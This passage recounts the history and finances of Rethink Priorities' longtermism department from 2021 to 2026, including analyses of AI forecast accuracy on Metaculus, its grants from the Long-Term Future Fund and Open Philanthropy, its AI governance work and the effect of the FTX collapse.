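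At Peter Wildeford's suggestion, Dillon also looked at forecasts about AI. In *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021), he found 41 resolved questions asking whether some development would occur by a given date. The Brier score was 0.203, better than answering 50% every time but worse than he had found for Metaculus questions in general. The typical forecasts implied that about 17 of the 41 developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of so few happening would be about 2.5%. They were not independent, since one burst of progress could settle several at once, and Dillon called the result weak evidence that forecasters had expected progress too soon. Half the questions lasted 77 days or less, so they provide little evidence about how fast AI would advance over several years.

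His 16 numerical questions gave a clearer result. If the forecasters had been well calibrated, about eight of the answers would have fallen within their middle 50% range, but two did. They missed equally often in each direction, so they were overconfident but not consistently too optimistic or pessimistic about the pace of AI. Open Philanthropy later cited a Metaculus analysis of all 152 AI questions resolved by then, which also found that forecasts beat chance but were worse than the site's average.

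### Can anyone predict the effects of an action?

Bernard's project concerned a common objection to longtermism, that nobody can predict how an action will affect the far future. If that is true, possible long-run effects give no reason to choose one action over another, and people should decide by the effects they can foresee, which are mostly short-term. Economists and philosophers had debated the objection in theory, but Bernard thought there was little evidence on whether it was right.

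The best-known research on forecasting, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, found that accuracy fell quickly over three to five years. Bernard pointed out that Tetlock had studied "state" forecasts, which concern what the world will be like, such as a country's average income in 2030. Someone deciding where to give money needs an "impact" forecast of the difference an action will make, such as how much a school programme will raise its pupils' later earnings. Impact forecasts are hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without the action, such as what the same pupils would have earned without the programme.

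Randomised trials can avoid this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to receive a programme or not, and compare the two groups to measure its effect. Some measure it again years later. Bernard proposed to collect forecasts of these effects, compare them with the measured results at intervals of one to twenty years, and see how fast accuracy fell. Where a trial had several follow-ups, he could compare forecasts about the same programme over different lengths of time, which Dillon could not do with the PredictionBook data.

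The objection to longtermism would be stronger if forecasts became much less accurate within twenty years. It would be only slightly weaker if accuracy fell gradually, because longtermists care about periods hundreds of times longer, a gap Bernard acknowledged. The objection is also weaker against efforts to prevent human extinction, because extinction is permanent and forecasters mainly have to estimate the near-term risk.

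The LTFF awarded Bernard up to $55,000 for this in November 2020. Fund manager Oliver Habryka explained the decision in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020). He thought the question was important but was unsure that randomised trials were the best way to study it, and he could imagine Bernard not finding much. He relied partly on good references from researchers at the Global Priorities Institute and on a talk and paper by Bernard that had impressed him.

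The grant went to Bernard himself, not to RP. Habryka noted that Bernard might take less than he had asked for because RP had just hired him part-time for closely related work. His doctoral research covered similar topics, so he could continue the project after he moved to RP's neartermist team in 2021. But RP did not include any findings from the project among its longtermist achievements that year.

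### Messages, interns and the missing agenda

Rethink Priorities (RP) ran several polls and surveys for policy groups in 2021. It gave the results of commissioned research to its clients, so donors and other researchers had little to judge its polling by. In November 2021, RP planned to study how best to talk about longtermism with the public and policymakers, using surveys, message tests and focus groups. It had promised much the same a year earlier and reported no public findings in between.

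RP took on 11 interns and fellows across all its causes in 2021. It reported that several quickly found jobs at effective altruist organisations, including RP, but it did not say what the longtermist interns had researched or published. Since the programme existed mainly to train people, the jobs are probably a better measure of whether it worked than the research.

RP's November 2021 list of achievements also did not include the longtermist research agenda. RP said it would still "figure out possible additional research directions" outside AI for the team, which might mean more work on nuclear risk and forecasting or something new.

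## What did the department report and plan in November 2021, and what came of it?

The longtermism department had two researchers, Michael Aird and Linchuan Zhang, when Rethink Priorities (2021) published its annual review in November. RP reported that the department had continued to analyse nuclear risk that year, studied how accurate forecasts are and how to improve them, and started to set up a team on AI governance and strategy, for which it was still hiring.

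RP reported clearer results in other areas, saying that its work on farm animal policy in the European Union had moved several million dollars to better approaches. On nuclear risk, it reported only that it had engaged with relevant organisations and funders. On forecasting, it said it had provided analyses to effective altruists and to the rationalist community, an overlapping movement concerned with clear thinking. RP did not name any decision that someone had changed in either the nuclear risk or the forecasting entry.

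The staff were frank about this in a public question session later that month. When a reader asked what RP's comparative advantage was, Zhang named its animal research and called the longtermist and global health work "comparatively more junior and less proven". Aird had just spent about two hours reviewing the department's first year. He concluded that he should finish more of what he began by starting fewer posts, abandoning others sooner and turning down more side work, and his unpublished nuclear drafts support that conclusion.

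### Three years of figures

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 (8 FTE) | 16 (13 FTE) | 28 (24.75 FTE) |
| Spending | about $400,000 | about $833,000 | about $2.1 million |
| Share of time on longtermism | not given separately | 8% | 23% |
| Longtermist funding gap | $337,000 | $503,000 | $1.41 million |
| Deadline for raising the money | end of 2021 | end of 2021 | end of 2022 |

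The shares of time RP reported for 2021 add up to 109%: 61% for animals, 23% for longtermism, 9% for global health, 8% for research on the EA movement and 8% for other projects. RP did not explain the excess, though it may have counted some projects under two headings. Scaling the total down to 100% would leave longtermism with about 21%, still far more than the year before. The 23% figure is also plausible given the size of the team. RP's research staff grew from 10 FTE to 19.75 over the year, and 23% of that is between 2.3 and 4.5 FTE, which fits Zhang's estimate of about three FTE-years.

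The three funding gaps cover different periods, which complicates the apparent fourfold increase in two years. Rethink Priorities was raising money for the next two years in 2019, for roughly one in 2020, and for two again in 2021, when the gap was $1.41 million. When a reader noticed that some of the gaps were larger than the budgets for 2022, RP explained that it wanted to raise the money by the end of 2022 but spend it in 2022 and 2023. The $1.41 million comes to about $705,000 a year, 40% more than in 2020. This comparison is rough, because in 2020 RP also wanted to hold twelve months' reserves throughout 2021, so part of the $503,000 was for later spending.

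Longtermism also made up less than a third of RP's total fundraising goal each year: 19% in 2019, 32% in 2020 and 26% in 2021. RP put the full cost of a new researcher at about $130,000 a year, so $1.41 million would have paid for almost eleven researcher-years.

### What the users of RP's research thought

In the month before the review, RP interviewed leaders and decision-makers at EA organisations that used its research or that it hoped would use it. All of them read at least some of the research and considered some of it useful. RP concluded that it had helped about half of them improve at least one important decision. With about a quarter, the relationship was too new and RP had not yet produced anything relevant to them. It had failed to help the remaining quarter in the way it had hoped.

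Excluding new relationships, RP had helped about two in three. That is a respectable result, and RP deserves credit for reporting the failures in a post that asked for donations. But RP did not say how many people it had interviewed, had not finished the interviews, and chose the interviewees and interpreted their answers itself. The percentages cover all of RP's causes, and most of its work was on animals, so they are weak evidence about the longtermism department. RP had also surveyed 70 people in October 2020, but it shared the results only internally and with funders who asked.

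The interviewees had two main criticisms. They wanted RP to present its findings to them directly, for example in webinars, and they thought it sometimes spent a lot of time on analysis that had no bearing on any important decision. RP promised to work more closely with the people it was writing for. In AI governance, it had already agreed to do research for one of them.

### Open Philanthropy as client

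In July 2021 Open Philanthropy gave RP a contract for research on AI governance. Open Philanthropy lists the contract at $612,185, but it updated that figure in March 2022, so the original amount may have been different. The listed amount is nearly nine times the $70,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund had given RP that spring. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, which hoped the research would help inform its AI policy grantmaking strategy. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy added $2,728,319 over two years to expand the work, which was more than RP had spent on all its causes in 2021.

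Rethink Priorities (2022) later wrote that it had started the AI governance team at the request of "key stakeholders" in effective altruism. By contrast, when a reader asked in the November session why RP did not work on biosecurity, Zhang said that no major stakeholder had asked for it and that none of the department's hires had much experience or interest in it. He had tried to recruit a biosecurity intern that summer, but the strongest candidates had neither the background nor the interest. He estimated about a 20% chance that, without a strong specialist, RP would prioritise biosecurity within six months.

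Aird would have liked RP to concentrate much more on longtermism. He still approved of letting demand guide its growth, because that approach might be why RP had come to work on longtermism at all. He also thought RP's departments competed with each other less than outsiders might expect, since each drew on somewhat different donors and job applicants.

A single large client solved several of the department's problems. The client needed the research for a decision it had to make, a purpose that RP's interviewees had found missing elsewhere. It gave the team one subject, in place of the unrelated proposals that Asya Bergal had reviewed. It also paid for a team of a useful size. The three earlier grants for longtermist work had been between $57,000 and $70,000 each, and RP would have needed about twenty of these a year to match the two-year grant.

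RP itself described the main drawback in the same review, where it asked for donations from outside its main funders to protect it if one of them changed direction, and to let it follow its own research agenda without fear of losing a big funder. It added that large funders often covered only 25% to 50% of what it needed. Staff later clarified that they meant several applications for which a funder had given a quarter or half of the amount requested. A year later, RP added that, however secure its funding was, its work might achieve very little if the research did not change its main funder's thinking.

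RP also became less open, and did not publish much of the AI governance work that clients commissioned in 2022. It had written some of this work quickly for one purpose and did not think it worth adapting. In other cases it worried about information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. These reasons were reasonable, but withholding the work weakened Matt Wage's argument from openness, because outsiders could no longer judge much of the department's most expensive work.

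Taking the contract still seems the right decision for a department of two people. The alternative was probably to remain very small, and RP could look for other clients once it had a team.

### Two plans for 2022

RP's main plan for the department was to build a team of permanent researchers and rotating fellows to work on AI governance for Open Philanthropy. RP also planned to choose topics for the rest of the department.

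In the November session, Peter Wildeford said AI governance was the only direction RP was certain about. The others would depend largely on whom it hired, and also on which subjects other people were neglecting and where RP had an advantage. Aird expected to consult funders, policy advisers and senior researchers, but the department had not yet done its planning for the year. He said it was already "drowning in good project ideas" and did not have enough people to carry them out. RP staff thought that, apart from money, a shortage of managers was the biggest limit on growth. The summer internship, which doubled RP's size for three months, had eased this a little.

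A reader asked whether RP's longtermist work really lacked money, since longtermist causes were usually thought to have plenty. Wildeford answered "mostly yes", but he was moderately confident that Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview Philanthropy and others could meet much of the request. He said RP had not asked them yet. He still wanted other donors because their money would let RP expand sooner and with more certainty, and spend less time fundraising. A colleague thought RP's survey team had a bigger funding shortage than the longtermism department and suggested that donors pay for surveys on longtermist questions.

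A small donor should have given these answers more weight than the $1.41 million figure, because if large funders were likely to fill the gap, a donation would mostly have saved those funders money or let the work happen slightly sooner. Events supported Wildeford's guess. Open Philanthropy's two-year grant arrived four months later, and at the end of 2022 RP wrote that a lack of funding had not notably constrained the longtermism department that year.

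### What RP built in 2022

In the November session, one RP staff member was optimistic that the organization could double in size in two or three years. It grew from 28 staff to 58 in one year, and expected to spend about $7.5 million in 2022. RP spent 36% of its time on longtermism, the same share as on animal welfare. The longtermism department grew from 3 people to 19, including research assistants, temporary fellows and contractors, and RP divided it into an AI Governance and Strategy team of 12 and a General Longtermism team of 7.

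RP therefore carried out its first plan. The AI team studied how governments might monitor or restrict the chips used for AI, and whether the United States and China could reach agreements on AI safety. It was assembling a database of AI policies that the US government could adopt. With Muehlhauser, it developed a survey of experts on medium-term goals for AI governance. RP thought the survey could influence Open Philanthropy's grants. The team also ran a retreat on AI strategy for about 35 researchers and practitioners, and advised Epoch, a new organisation that forecasts the development of advanced AI. Many of these projects were unfinished at the end of the year, so it was too early to tell whether they had changed any decisions.

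The team also became a little more independent. In 2021 RP had described its work as done on behalf of Open Philanthropy, but for 2023 it said that Open Philanthropy, other stakeholders and RP's own judgement would all guide the team's priorities. Across RP as a whole, though, projects were most often meant to have an effect by influencing Open Philanthropy.

The second plan went less well. Zhang led the General Longtermism team, which RP set up to help create "megaprojects", projects that could reduce existential risk while spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. RP set up the team largely to work with the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Zhang reported that from January to November 2022 the team averaged about five full-time-equivalent staff and spent about $721,000, including $179,000 on operations. That is about $159,000 per year of full-time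 work, compared with the $130,000 RP had quoted to donors.

The team first collected a few hundred project ideas and cut them to slightly more than 100. It then scored each for potential impact, tractability, cost, risk of doing harm, and suitability for RP. Researchers spent about ten hours on each idea they wanted to examine further. They had planned to do 20 of these short studies before reviewing the approach, and had finished 13 when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

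By then the team had moved away from very large projects. It had found cost-effective small projects much easier to identify, and some members preferred working on them. One researcher ran a ten-day camp that introduced 13 Brazilian university students to effective altruism and longtermism. Another co-founded a careers service for experienced professionals. A third investigated ultraviolet light as a way to stop airborne diseases spreading indoors, so RP did some biosecurity work after all. Zhang had less success with shelters for surviving a global catastrophe. He did not find suitable leaders for the full project and rated his own efforts to coordinate related work as mediocre to poor.

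The collapse of FTX removed most of the remaining case for megaprojects. Zhang estimated, without a rigorous analysis, that the money available to effective altruism had fallen to about a quarter of its level at the start of the year, partly because technology shares had dropped. His team had enough money from other sources to last until the end of 2023. RP had been right to worry about losing a major funder. The team working closely with the FTX Future Fund had to change course, but the AI team still had its two-year grant.

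Neither of the department's older subjects became a lasting programme. The General Longtermism team broke nuclear risk down into its most important questions and sent the result to a funder. On forecasting, Zhang advised someone who wanted to found an early-warning centre for global crises. At the end of 2022 RP was still planning, as it had been a year earlier, to work out research directions for the non-AI part of the department. The two leading options Zhang saw were to keep helping new longtermist projects or to join the AI team.

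### The successor teams

The General Longtermism team chose the first option and renamed itself the Existential Security team in spring 2023. Ben Snodin, writing for Rethink Priorities (2023), said the team would spend 65% of its time helping people to start longtermist projects, and that money was now the main obstacle to hiring. A month later the team narrowed this work to projects about AI, while Zhang pursued separate research. The AI governance team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Aird co-founded. A later Open Philanthropy grant of $2.1 million supported both groups and most of RP's other research. By April 2026, Rethink Priorities no longer listed an Existential Security team or any of the five researchers who had belonged to it in 2023. Davis was the only chief executive, and Wildeford was listed only as a co-founder. Aird now runs the AI programme at Longview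 Philanthropy and advises the institute, according to *Michael Aird*, a profile by MATS, an AI safety training programme whose board he sits on. RP has since returned to the subject with new staff. In *Rethink Priorities*, a November 2025 update for donors, Davis announced initiatives on AI strategy and "AI cognition". Rethink Priorities' *2026 Funding Opportunities* (2025) estimated that about $2.5 million in unrestricted donations could expand a group of projects including AI cognition and digital minds.
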